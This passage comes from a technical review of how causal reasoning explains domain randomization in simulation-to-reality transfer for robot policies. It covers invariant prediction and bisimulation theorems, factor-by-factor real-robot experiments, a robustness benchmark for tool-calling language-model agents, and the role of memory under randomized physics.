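Mozifian and colleagues offer two theorems about domain randomization itself. The first assumes that the reward R is a linear function of state variables X1 to Xn, with Gaussian noise:

R = β1X1 + … + βnXn + noise.

The variables with nonzero weights are the reward's causal parents. By the theorem, these parents are identifiable if training includes an intervention on every state variable. Mozifian and colleagues use this result to support their advice that random settings need not be realistic.

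The result comes from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), in which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction. In its original form, the result also requires data from the undisturbed system, and if an experiment fixes a variable at one value, that value must differ from the variable's average. To see why, let Y = X1 + X2 + noise and X2 = −X1 + noise, where X1 and the noise in X2 have the same distribution with mean zero. Setting either variable to zero leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the data fit the hypothesis that Y has no causes. Random settings are unlikely to produce this coincidence.

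Intervening once on each variable is enough to identify the target's direct causes, but it is not always necessary. If one of those causes is directly affected by all the others and affects none of them, intervening on it alone will usually identify all of them. The problem would be easier still if a simulator drew every state variable independently. Only the direct causes of the reward would then be correlated with it, and ordinary regression would find them, as in a randomized trial.

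The theorem is less relevant to camera-based policies than it seems, because it assumes that the learner already has the state variables. A simulated reward is code, so an engineer can usually find its parents by reading the program. The hard part is learning which features of the image reveal them. The experiments don't match the theorem either, because they randomize only the rendering. Changing the colour of the table or background does not intervene on any of X1 to Xn.

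Adding wall colour to the list of state variables wouldn't fix the argument. Peters and colleagues note that intervening on a variable that is independent of all the others, including the target, doesn't help identify the target's parents. The colour of a simulated wall is usually such a variable. Randomizing it may still make a policy more robust, but not by helping the learner discover what causes the reward.

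Knowing the reward's parents also isn't enough to act well. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but future rewards also depend on how fast the cart and pole are moving. An agent therefore needs to know the reward's parents, their parents and so on, which are together called its ancestors.

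### Bisimilar decision problems

The second theorem drops the linear model and uses bisimulation, a precise definition of when two states are equivalent for the purpose of choosing actions. States s1 and s2 are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group G of bisimilar states,

R(s1, a) = R(s2, a) and P(G | s1, a) = P(G | s2, a).

The first equation compares the expected rewards, and the second compares the probabilities of moving into each group. The definition is circular on purpose, because two states are equivalent only if they lead to equivalent states.

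Zhang and colleagues illustrate bisimilarity with a dishwashing robot. Suppose the robot faces a dirty plate in a kitchen with either striped or plain wallpaper. In both kitchens, washing earns a reward of 1 and produces a clean plate, while waiting earns nothing and leaves the plate dirty. The two states are bisimilar, so the robot can ignore the wallpaper. If washing used up the last of the soap only in the striped kitchen, the immediate reward would be the same but later rewards would differ. The states would then no longer be bisimilar, and the robot could not ignore the wallpaper.

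The same idea applies to whole decision problems. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Two MDPs are bisimilar if merging the bisimilar states in each gives the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues connected this idea with causal inference through block MDPs, which Du and colleagues had introduced in 2019. In a block MDP, the agent sees observations instead of states, but each observation can come from only one state. Zhang and colleagues consider families of environments that share the same states, dynamics and rewards but turn states into images differently. Visual domain randomization fits this description as long as each image can still come from only one state. The condition fails if, for example, a robot must pick up only red blocks and a white block under a red lamp looks just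 like a red block under a white lamp.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the observation is a list of variables and each environment intervenes on one of them, keeping only the reward's ancestors groups the states into a valid bisimulation in every environment. Mozifian and colleagues cite this result for the stronger claim that the ancestors give the coarsest possible grouping. That claim fails if only the sum of two variables affects present and future rewards, because the states (1, 2) and (2, 1) are then bisimilar, but keeping both variables separates them.

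Mozifian and colleagues define a valid intervention as one that improves generalization, and their second theorem states that an intervention is valid if it produces an MDP that is bisimilar to the original. Their proof, however, relies on a principle from causal inference that interventions are valid unless they act on the target, which here means the reward and the dynamics of future reward. An intervention that leaves the target's mechanism alone doesn't mislead the learner about that mechanism, but it isn't guaranteed to improve generalization.

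Counterexamples are easy to find. Repainting the underside of a table gives a bisimilar problem, but doesn't help the policy if the camera never sees the underside. Randomization can also do harm without changing the task, as random backgrounds did in Slaoui and colleagues' car-racing game.

Bisimilarity does imply the weaker conclusion that one policy can be optimal in every randomized scene, provided that each image reveals the relevant state. Suppose that a policy's choices depend only on which group of bisimilar states it is in. If it starts in equivalent states of two bisimilar MDPs, its expected first reward is the same in both, and so are its chances of reaching each group next. Repeating the argument at each step shows that its expected return is also the same. The same policy can therefore be optimal in both, although training may fail to find it.

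Zhang and colleagues also bound the error of a model that predicts the next state from an encoded image. If the error in the original environment is less than δ, the expected error in a new bisimilar environment is at most

δ + 2L·W.

L limits how quickly the dynamics change as the encoded state changes. W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of encoded states in the two environments, roughly how far one distribution has to move to match the other. If the encoder maps real and simulated images of the same situations to the same encoded states, W is small. If a real kitchen's wallpaper changes the encoder's output, W can be large even though the kitchen is bisimilar to the simulated one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's conditions are difficult to guarantee in practice.

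One method learns a representation shared across environments and another specific to each. After training on images of a simulated running cheetah with two background colours, it predicted the cheetah's movements against new colours with lower error than a model trained on the pooled images. With only one background colour in training, the method had no basis for separating the cheetah from the background.

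### Do the guarantees depend on causality?

The theorems on content and bisimulation both rely on something that stays the same while something else changes. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) show that 30 existing identifiability results are special cases of one theorem built on this idea. The theorem has two main conditions. First, the representation must retain all the information about the invariant variables and show the same invariance they do. Second, the changes must be rich enough that any dependence on another variable would break the invariance. The invariant variables are then block-identified.

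The results differ in what stays the same. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' pairs, the content keeps its exact value. Across two environments with different interventions, what stays the same may be a variable's distribution. For IRM and V-REx, it is the loss of the best predictor. Whether a given set of environments varies enough is a separate question, as Rosenfeld and colleagues' environment counts show.

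Yao and colleagues tested whether the changes have to be causal interventions. They simulated a chain in which z1 affects z2 and z2 affects z3, then replaced z2 with new random values but let z3 keep responding to the old ones. They call this a "nintervention". No real intervention could do it, since changing a cause should change its effects. A standard method still recovered the two invariant variables, z1 and z3. Regressions explained 86% of the variation in z1 and 87% in z3, but only 7% in z2.

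This weakens one version of the causal account of domain randomization. To recover the features that stay the same, the engineer must know what stayed the same but need not have carried out a genuine intervention. The causal diagram remains useful for judging whether a change will leave the right action unaffected, and Yao and colleagues still need causal assumptions to work out which hidden variables affect which.

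They also tried the principle on real videos of ants to estimate how a chemical affects grooming. With ordinary training on a subset of the experiments, the bias in the estimate averaged 100% of the true effect. A moderate V-REx penalty reduced the bias to 20%, but very large penalties made the model less accurate.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies similar conditions to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It proves that the factors relevant to the reward can be identified, up to an invertible map, if the representation is invariant across environments and sufficient for the task, and if the environments vary enough.

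Yao and colleagues prove that the variables that change are not identifiable in general, because no condition constrains how the representation encodes them. They can become identifiable if they are independent of the invariant variables and the encoder loses no information. Independent randomization in a simulator can meet the first requirement.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) identifies the changing variables under other conditions. Every direct cause of a varied variable must also be varied, and the interventions must together shift the distribution in as many independent directions as there are varied variables. Each intervention may affect several variables at once, and the learner need not know which. This theorem suits an engineer who wants to recover the task-relevant state by varying that state rather than the nuisances around it.

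Acartürk and colleagues applied the approach to a simulated robot arm seen by two cameras. In a version that met the stricter assumptions of earlier theory, their method learned the arm's six joint angles without labels during training, about as accurately as a supervised method that had labels for 5% of the data. The supervised method was far more accurate when it had labels for all the data.

In a harder version, the joints moved together in continuous video, which violated the new theorem's assumptions too. The part of the representation reserved for the joints explained 61% of the variation in their angles, compared with 23% without the causal penalty. The camera positions, lighting and background never changed in either version, so the experiments don't test whether the recovered joint angles would remain accurate in a different room.

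## How well does the causal view explain transfer of vision-based robot policies?

The causal view partly explains how well policies transfer from a simulator to a real robot. In the most thorough experiment so far, randomizing a visual nuisance helped most when that nuisance differed in the real test, as the view predicts. But randomizing table height, which a policy must not ignore, produced the largest gain of any single factor. Reinforcement learning and better rendering produced even larger gains.

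### What the causal view and its rivals predict

On the causal view, randomizing a nuisance variable should help if its values in reality differ from those in the simulator, because the policy learns not to depend on it. The random values don't have to look realistic. Randomizing something that is already the same in both should bring little benefit, since depending on it doesn't hurt transfer.

Tobin and colleagues (2017) favoured a rival explanation, coverage, in which enough variety in training makes reality one more variation. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, turn this into the condition that the randomized simulator should be able to produce every image the real camera might take. Coverage therefore predicts a gain from varying anything whose real value lies outside the training data, whether or not the policy should respond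 to it.

Many engineers think this way. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a mobile robot in simulated kitchens, lists object colours, camera positions, object masses and cabinet heights together as settings to randomize. It justifies randomizing them all by the broad range of conditions the policy will see.

Taken literally, the coverage condition is too easy to meet. Images made of random pixels could in principle include every possible photograph, but nobody would expect a robot to learn from them. *Physical AI* similarly argues that a simulator setting's range can contain the true value and still be of little use if training almost never draws values near it. The coverage explanation therefore has to require many training examples that resemble reality.

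The other main rival to the causal explanation is regularization. If variety helps only by preventing overfitting to one simulator, the choice of what to vary shouldn't matter much, and performance should improve on all kinds of tests, not mainly on those that change the randomized factor.

These explanations often overlap. If a lamp is fixed in one place in the simulator but hangs elsewhere in reality, its position is both a nuisance that differs between the two and a gap in coverage. The explanations differ on variables that change the right action, on realism, and on where the gains should appear.

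### A factor-by-factor test

Jin and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, to control a two-armed robot. The tasks were pressing a bell, putting a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. The model saw the scene through one camera and learned by imitating simulated demonstrations. Each training setting had its own 100 demonstrations per task, so settings with more randomization did not have more data.

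They then tested the policies on a real robot without further training. The base scene had a white background, ordinary lighting, familiar objects and no distractors. Other tests changed the tablecloth, the lighting or the target objects, or added up to eight distractors. They ran 1,560 real trials per training setting across the five tasks, and more than 10,000 in the whole study. The table gives the average success rate over the five tasks.

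| Randomized in the simulator | Real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distractor objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Wall and table textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| Table height, camera position and textures | 34% |
| All five factors | 38% |

The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. With all five factors randomized, the robot stacked the bowls in 63% of trials but hit the block in only 12%.

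### Gains from randomizing appearance

Textures, lighting and distractors are all nuisances, and the real tests varied each separately, so we can check where the gains appeared. The next table pools all the trials and compares each setting with the policies trained without randomization, in percentage points.

| Randomized factor | Gain in tests that changed this factor | Gain in all other tests |
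|---|---|---|
| Distractor objects | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Lighting | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Wall and table textures | 11.4 | 6.6 |

Randomizing a factor during training helped most in the tests that changed that factor. The pattern is clearest for distractors. When there were distractors on the table, policies trained with distractors succeeded in 32 of 360 trials, compared with 14 of 360 for policies trained without them. In all other trials, the two groups did about equally well, with 95 and 93 successes out of 1,200. Tobin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2017.

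Plain regularization doesn't explain this result well. If random objects had helped only by making the demonstrations harder to memorize, the policies should also have improved on a clear table. The wider gains from lighting and textures are harder to interpret because, although they could come from regularization, the laboratory's walls and lamps differed from the simulator's even in the base scene. Every real test therefore also tested the policies on new lighting and textures.

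Randomization also left much of the performance loss in place. Distractors lowered the robot's success rate more than any other change in the real tests. Even policies trained with all five factors randomized succeeded half the time in the base scene but only 24% of the time with distractors. Under the causal view, an ideal learner would show no such drop, but these policies had seen only 100 arrangements of distractors per task, so their training was far from ideal.

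### Why table height is awkward for the causal view

Randomizing table height raised success more than randomizing any other factor, even though none of the real tests deliberately varied the height. The gain was largest in the base scene, where success rose from 12.5% to 42%. Table height is a context variable, because if the table is 2 centimetres higher, the robot's hand has to stop 2 centimetres higher. The benefit of randomizing it therefore can't come from teaching the policy to ignore it.

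A likely explanation is that a policy trained at a single table height can learn a fixed movement. If the simulated table is always 75 centimetres high, the rule "lower the hand to 75 centimetres" fits the demonstrations as well as the rule "lower the hand to the bell in the image". Jin and colleagues varied the height by up to 3 centimetres in either direction. This makes the fixed rule typically wrong by about 1.7 centimetres, so training favours the rule that uses the image. The variation matters even if the real table's height never changes, because a fixed rule learned in simulation would miss every time on a table that is a centimetre higher or lower than the simulated one.

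Jin and colleagues explain the gain similarly, arguing that spatial variation ties the robot's movements more closely to what it sees. A causal diagram can represent this too, with table height as a cause of the right action. Intervening on table height shows the learner how the action depends on it. But this account differs from the one about nuisances, because the policy learns to use the randomized variable.

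The coverage explanation accounts for the result without modification, since a training set with a single table height doesn't include a real table that differs slightly from the simulated one. Testing with the real table well outside the 6-centimetre range could help separate the two explanations. A policy that has learned to locate the bell in the image might still press it, whereas coverage gives no reason to expect success there.

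Camera position is a nuisance variable that the policy still has to take into account, as in the 2017 experiment. Randomizing it by no more than a centimetre raised average success from 7% to 21%. Engineers can rarely place a real camera exactly where the simulated one was. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes measuring the real camera's position, adjusting the simulator to match, and randomizing within a small range to allow for the remaining error. Both the causal view and coverage predict a gain from randomizing camera position, because it is almost certain to differ between simulation and reality.

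### Do spatial factors always matter more?

Jin and colleagues conclude that spatial variation drives transfer and that variation in appearance is secondary. *AffordSim* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real-world test where a robot had to put a banana on a plate. The VLA model π0.5 succeeded in 50% of trials when training varied the background, the lighting and the objects' positions. Its success rate was 40% without varied lighting, 30% without varied backgrounds and 10% without varied positions. Each figure comes from only 10 trials, so the difference between 40% and 50% is a single success. The large effect of position is also unsurprising, because an object's position is part of the task-relevant state, and a robot trained with the banana always in one place doesn't need to learn to locate it.

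A second experiment in *AffordSim* varied how widely the positions were spread in training. Success improved when the training range went somewhat beyond the 10-centimetre range used in the real test, but did not keep improving as the range widened further. If coverage only required the training range to include the real conditions, going beyond 10 centimetres should not have helped. But the wider ranges also came with more demonstrations, which could explain the gain.

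*VLK* (2026) found the opposite ranking for a humanoid robot walking through a simulated laboratory. The test varied both the lighting and the camera.

| Randomized in training | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera | 48% |
| Lighting | 87% |
| Both | 90% |

There is probably no general ranking of factors. How much it helps to randomize a factor depends on how much that factor differs between training and test, and on how precisely the task depends on it. A centimetre matters much more when a hand has to press a bell than when a robot crosses a room. The causal view and coverage can both accommodate this. Regularization fits it less well, because random camera positions also increase variety but added only 7 points.

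### Changing the scene at every step

In the experiments above, Jin and colleagues drew each random setting once per episode. When they instead drew new settings at every simulation step, average real-world success rose from 21% to 27% for camera position, from 15% to 21% for textures, and from 13% to 14% for lighting. They kept table height and distractors constant within an episode because changing them mid-movement would disrupt the task.

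The causal view can explain the gain through chance correlations. With one draw per episode, the 100 demonstrations of a task contain 100 backgrounds, each seen with only one arrangement of objects. A policy can learn to recognize a background and repeat the movement paired with it. The five tasks take about 160 steps on average, so drawing a background at every step gives roughly 16,000 draws for each task. In the earlier linear example, the weight that a nuisance acquires by chance shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so it would be about 13 times smaller here.

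Jin and colleagues describe the same benefit as less overfitting to static scenes. The causal and regularization explanations are hard to tell apart here, because a policy that memorizes a demonstration by its background is relying on a chance correlation. Randomization also improves coverage, since the policy sees many more textures.

The tablecloth's pattern changes several times a second in these videos, which makes them even less realistic than ordinary randomized ones. The flicker didn't harm the policy, but this is weak evidence that realism is unnecessary, because OpenVLA-OFT computes its actions from the current image alone and can't detect changes between frames.

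### Does realism matter?

Several recent experiments have found large benefits from realism, but not all of them test Mozifian and colleagues' claim that random settings need not look realistic.

Jin and colleagues compared three levels of rendering while randomizing all five factors. With a basic renderer, the average real-world success rate was 15%. Ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through a scene, raised it to 30%, and more accurate ray tracing with noise removal raised it to 38%. The second improvement, which Jin and colleagues call marginal, was about half as large as the first, and in the cup task it raised success from 23% to 41%. Physical realism had a smaller effect. When they almost eliminated gravity and friction from the simulator but kept the best rendering, average success fell from 38% to 30%.

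As early as 2020, Alghonaim and Johns found that a small number of high-quality simulated images was better than a large number of low-quality ones.

These results do not contradict the claim, because it concerns only the random settings, q(n), whereas ray tracing improves the rendering process, p(x | s, n). The causal view therefore does not imply that realism is unnecessary.

A fair test of the claim would change only how realistic the random settings are. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) comes closest to this. It trained humanoid robots to open doors from camera images and tested them in scenes that looked unfamiliar. The ranges below cover the door-opening tasks.

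| Visual randomization in training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 5–20% |
| Random solid colours and random lighting | 65.8–70% |
| Photorealistic materials and random lighting | 81–86% |

Most of the gain came from solid colours that real doors are unlikely to have, which supports Mozifian and colleagues. Realistic materials added about 15 points. The causal view may well explain this extra gain, since the materials also varied in pattern and gloss and so randomized more of the dimensions that vary in reality. But if every advantage of realistic settings counts as evidence of a missing dimension, no experiment can refute the view.

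In a harder case, *DemoFoundry* (2026) compared ordinary randomization in a simulator with a generative video model that turns simulated demonstrations into photorealistic videos. An engineer varies the videos' appearance by editing the text prompt. Both training sets varied the same kinds of things as the real test, in which π0.5 had to put an object on a tray.

| Change in the real test | Successes with simulator randomization | Successes with photorealistic variation |
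|---|---|---|
| Green bottle | 5 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| New background colour | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| New lighting | 2 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

If varying the right factors were enough, the two policies should have done about equally well. The coverage explanation evidently can't account for the gap just by listing the factors that training covers, either. The most plausible reason for the gap is that the simulator gave every training image the same artificial look, whatever its colours and lighting, and the real camera's images lacked that look. The causal view can describe the look as a nuisance that nobody randomized, but it gives engineers no way to notice such a nuisance in advance.

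However, removing every difference between simulated and real images isn't always best. *Physical AI* reviews a study of robots that learned to push objects from a mixture of simulated and real images. The best policies could distinguish the two kinds of images, and a modest visual difference between them helped. The simulator's physics was slightly wrong, so the right push differed slightly between simulation and reality. The source of the image was therefore a context variable, and a policy that ignored it would have had to compromise between the two pushes.

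### What reinforcement learning adds

Up to this point, Jin and colleagues had trained their policies only to imitate demonstrations. In their last experiment, they trained a policy in the simulator by rewarding it for completing the task. They changed the model's output layer to do this, so its starting performance differs slightly from that reported above.

| Training | Real success |
|---|---|
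| Imitation, no randomization | 5.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, no randomization | 33.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with randomization | 42.8% |

Practice in an unvaried simulator raised the policy's success rate by almost 28 percentage points, bringing it close to the 38% that imitation reached with all five factors randomized. The causal view of nuisances can't explain this gain, because nobody had intervened on a nuisance.

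Demonstrations show a robot only what to do when everything is going well, a weakness of imitation that has little to do with appearance. After a small mistake, the robot is in a position that no demonstration covered, and its next action is likely to be worse. *Physical AI* quotes a theorem by Ross and Bagnell (2010) on this problem. If an imitating policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of the demonstrated path, its extra loss over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the extra loss.

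During practice, the robot makes its own mistakes and receives a reward only if it recovers from them. It therefore encounters many more combinations of hand and object positions than the demonstrations contain. Randomizing table height similarly taught the policy to respond to a wider range of states. Part of the apparent gap between simulation and reality may arise because policies that have learned a nearly fixed movement are fragile.

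Adding randomization to reinforcement learning raised success by another 9 points. The gain was between 8 and 10 points in every kind of real test, including the base scene. Under the causal view, we would expect larger gains where the background, lighting or distractors changed. A uniform gain looks more like regularization, or the effect of varying the camera and table, which would help in every scene.

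### Randomized tools for language-model agents

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to software in *AgentRobustBench*. An AI agent is given a request and a list of available tools, and must write a call with the right tool name and arguments. The researchers altered 199 such tasks in 22 ways that resemble faults in real systems, and tested 21 models, most with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

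Some of the alterations are nuisances that leave the correct call unchanged. They include typing errors, reworded tool descriptions and extra tools, even an extra tool with the same name as the correct one.

Other alterations require the agent to respond. One group adds a second, similar tool, and the request usually also asks for the cheapest or fastest option. In four of these six alterations, the original tool is still correct, but the agent has to check the descriptions instead of trusting names that suggest low cost or high speed. In the other two, the correct tool is a new one with an abbreviated name. In the last group, the first call returns an error, such as a timeout, and the agent has to try again.

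Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on altered examples instead of ordinary ones. They left out the errors that appear while a tool is running. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate this model was than a version trained on ordinary examples.

| Alteration | Correct response | Loss after ordinary training | Loss after randomized training |
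|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and rewording | Same call | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Extra or duplicate tools | Same call | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Cost or speed requirements | Check the descriptions; sometimes choose a new tool | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Error after the first call | Try again | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Typing errors and rewording lowered every model's performance by less than 5 points on average, so randomization had little left to improve. Across all the models, performance fell most under the alterations that required a different response, by about 40 points for cost and speed and 30 for errors.

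The duplicate tools are a problem for the causal view. Training randomized these nuisances, yet the model still lost as much accuracy as before. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to tell the duplicates apart.

On the cost and speed tasks, the randomized model was right 44% of the time when the original tool remained correct, but only 13% when it had to switch to the new, abbreviated tool. A further experiment tested whether the improvement depended on having seen such tasks in training. Ordinary training gave 18.8% accuracy on them. Training with typing errors, rewording and extra tools raised this to 23.0%, even though the training data included no cost or speed requirements. Including those requirements in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the factor that the test changed, and a smaller part came from other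 kinds of variation.

The improvement after errors is stranger, because training included no errors. Failures fell from 808 to 702 out of 1,194 tests. The agent gave up without making a second call in 240 cases, down from 380, but made a wrong second call in 462, up from 428. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on difficult examples made the agent more persistent. Neither the causal view nor coverage predicts this, since the agent learned a general habit that happened to help in a situation nobody had randomized.

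## Does the causal view cover randomized physics?

The causal view only partly covers randomized physics. Friction, mass, motor strength and the delay between command and movement are usually context variables, like the table height that mattered so much in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The right action depends on these variables no matter how the simulator samples them, so the argument from independence doesn't apply.

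A policy trained on random physics can therefore either learn one behavior that works tolerably in every physics setting or infer which setting it is in.

### Pushing a block on two tables

Suppose a robot has to push a 1-kilogram block so that it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. On a smooth table, friction is 2 newtons, so the right force is 4 newtons. On a rough table, friction is 6 newtons, so the right force is 8 newtons. The tables look identical, and the simulator picks one at random for each episode. In each episode the robot makes ten pushes, each starting with the block at rest. The loss for each push is the squared difference between the robot's force and the right force.

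A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. It can't tell the tables apart, so it has to use a single force F on both. Its average loss per push is

½(F − 4)² + ½(F − 8)²,

which is lowest at F = 6, where the loss is 4. This compromise is wrong on both tables. On the smooth one, the block accelerates twice as fast as it should. On the rough one, the push only matches the friction, and the block doesn't move.

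A policy with memory can start with the same 6-newton push and adjust to the result. If the block moves, the table is smooth and the remaining pushes should be 4 newtons; otherwise they should be 8.

| Policy | Smooth table | Rough table | Loss over ten pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 6 N every time | 6 N every time | 40 |
| With memory | 6 N once, then 4 N | 6 N once, then 8 N | 4 |
| Told the friction in advance | 4 N every time | 8 N every time | 0 |

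The best compromise also depends on the penalty for each mistake. If the penalty for pushing too hard is three times the penalty for pushing too gently, the best single force drops to 5 newtons. The policy becomes more cautious, and the block on the rough table still never moves.

Only the memoryless policy acts the same way whatever the friction, and this invariance causes its loss. In the earlier example of X1 − X2, the learner used a random nuisance to keep its answer the same, but here the answer has to change with friction.

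Randomizing friction can still break a shortcut. If every rough table in the simulator were dark, a policy could infer friction from colour, and it would fail on a dark, smooth table. Sampling friction and colour independently prevents this. But real surfaces often look as rough as they are, so independent sampling also removes a useful clue, and the robot has to discover the friction by pushing.

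### Two ways to use memory

System identification means estimating a machine's physical parameters from its behaviour. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes an explicit version from an implicit one. In the explicit version, a separate module estimates parameters such as mass and friction and passes them to the policy, so someone must decide in advance which parameters matter. In the implicit version, the policy is a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Training on rewards determines what the memory stores, so nobody has to list the parameters.

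Memory can help even if the policy never identifies anything. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with a single state x and a control u:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), where a is either 1.1 or −1.1.

Without control, the state grows in magnitude by 10% at every step. A memoryless linear controller u(t) = k·x(t) stabilizes the system only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1, k must be between −2.1 and −0.1, and for a = −1.1 it must be between 0.1 and 2.1. No k satisfies both conditions, so randomized training can't find a memoryless linear controller that stabilizes the system for both values of a.

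The controller u(t) = −0.21·x(t−1) stabilizes both systems without determining the sign of a. Over two steps, an uncontrolled state is multiplied by a², which is 1.21 for either sign, so a correction based on the previous state always pushes in the right direction. A controller that determined the sign could set u(t) = −a·x(t) and bring the state to zero in one step. Success with memory is therefore weak evidence that a policy has inferred the physics, since the memory may only have made a better compromise possible.

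### Evidence from a pushing arm and a robot hand

Peng and colleagues trained a Fetch arm in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of its joints, and the puck's mass and friction. Most of these stayed constant within an episode, so a policy had time to infer them. The researchers did little to match the simulator to the real arm, and the same commands produced clearly different movements in each. They tested four kinds of policy without any training on the real arm.

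| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, randomized physics | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last 8 states and actions as input, randomized physics | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless, randomized physics | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, fixed physics | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization made the larger difference. The memoryless policy's 67% also shows that a compromise can work fairly well when the robot sees the puck's position and speed at every step and can correct its mistakes. The recurrent policy did better, but chance would produce a gap this large in its favour about one time in ten if the two were equally reliable. Memory could also have helped by averaging out noise in the robot's measurements.

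Holding one factor constant during training lowered the recurrent policy's success rate on the real robot from 89% to 64% when that factor was the arm's masses, 48% when it was the puck's friction, and 29% when it was the time between actions, which is a simple model of delay. Training without noise in the simulated measurements lowered the rate to 25%.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence about memory. The team, at OpenAI, trained a five-fingered Shadow hand in simulation to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. The score was the number of successes in a row, up to 50, before the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. On the real hand, a recurrent policy reached a median score of 13 in ten trials, while two memoryless versions reached 3.5 and 3. The recurrent policy scored above 10 in six trials,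 and each memoryless version did so in one.

In a simulator with fixed physics, memoryless and recurrent policies learned equally fast and did equally well. The recurrent policy did better only when the physics varied, as we would expect if it used its memory to adapt. After the policy had handled the block for 5 seconds, Andrychowicz and colleagues could tell from its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, where guessing would be right about half the time. This doesn't show that the policy acted on that information. On the real hand, the memoryless policies often got stuck until time ran out, much like the robot that pushes a block on a rough table with 6 newtons.

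The team tested the three designs on the real hand at different times, and repairs between tests may have changed its behaviour. Randomization also required much more training. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience with fixed physics, and reaching the same performance with everything randomized took about 100 years.

### A walking robot that did not need random physics

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) questioned whether randomized physics was necessary. They trained policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with fixed physics. With these policies, the real robot trotted and paced without further training. While trotting, it could carry an extra 10 kilograms and tolerate a delay of 16 milliseconds, compared with its actual delay of under 4 milliseconds.

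Randomizing the robot's mass, inertia, motor response and delay lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. The block example predicts this kind of loss because these policies had no memory. They had to allow for robots much heavier and slower to respond than the real one, and could not detect that they weren't controlling such a robot.

Randomization did help with delay. Policies trained with fixed physics failed when the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, whereas a policy trained on random delays of up to 20 milliseconds could handle 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the real robot. Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only the parameters that the simulator gets badly wrong.

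They also found two problems that random physics didn't solve. The pacing robot often fell sideways without an estimate of its body's speed. Speed is part of the robot's state, and varying the physics doesn't replace a missing measurement. Trotting policies failed when the motors held each joint stiffly to its target angle. The policies transferred with softer control, which let the joints yield when a foot hit the ground earlier or later than expected. Engineers can sometimes design the controls so that the right action depends less on uncertain physics, which leaves the policy with less to infer.

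The results for the arm and the walking robot are compatible. The arm's simulator was poorly calibrated, and the puck's motion depended directly on its friction. Laikago's manufacturer had measured the robot's body mass, typically to within 5%, and even the unrandomized policies tolerated much larger errors.

Recent systems still randomize many parameters, but they also give the policy a way to infer them. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories*, a 2025 paper on the GenMimic policy, trains a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy human movements. Training randomizes friction, mass, motor strength, controller settings and delay, and includes random pushes to the robot. A teacher policy first learns in simulation with the true parameters among its inputs, so it can learn how the right action depends on the physics. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher from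 a short history of the robot's movements, from which it has to infer whatever information about the physics affects the teacher's actions.

*Dex-One2Many* (2026) trains robot hands from a single human demonstration, using a recurrent policy and randomizing physical properties and delays. During training, a second network that evaluates the policy's progress receives the full state of the simulator. Peng and colleagues used a similar arrangement in 2017. The chapter on whole-body control in *Physical AI* has a section on estimation from a robot's observation history.

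### What memory can guarantee

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove conditions under which a policy with memory will do well in reality. They treat the simulator as a set of M decision problems with the same states, actions and rewards but different physics, and assume that reality is one of them. The simulator picks a problem at random at the start of each episode without revealing which. Training finds the policy with the best average return, and that policy can use everything it has observed so far. The "gap" is the best possible return in reality minus this policy's return there.

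For an episode of H steps, the gap is at most of order

D·√(M³·H·log(MH)).

D is an upper bound on the average number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, a task 100 times as long has a bound only 10 times as large, so the bound on the loss per step shrinks to a tenth. If the M problems differ clearly enough for the policy to tell them apart, the gap grows only as a power of log H. Without memory, the gap can grow in proportion to H in the worst case. This happens to the memoryless robot with the block, which loses 4 on every push.

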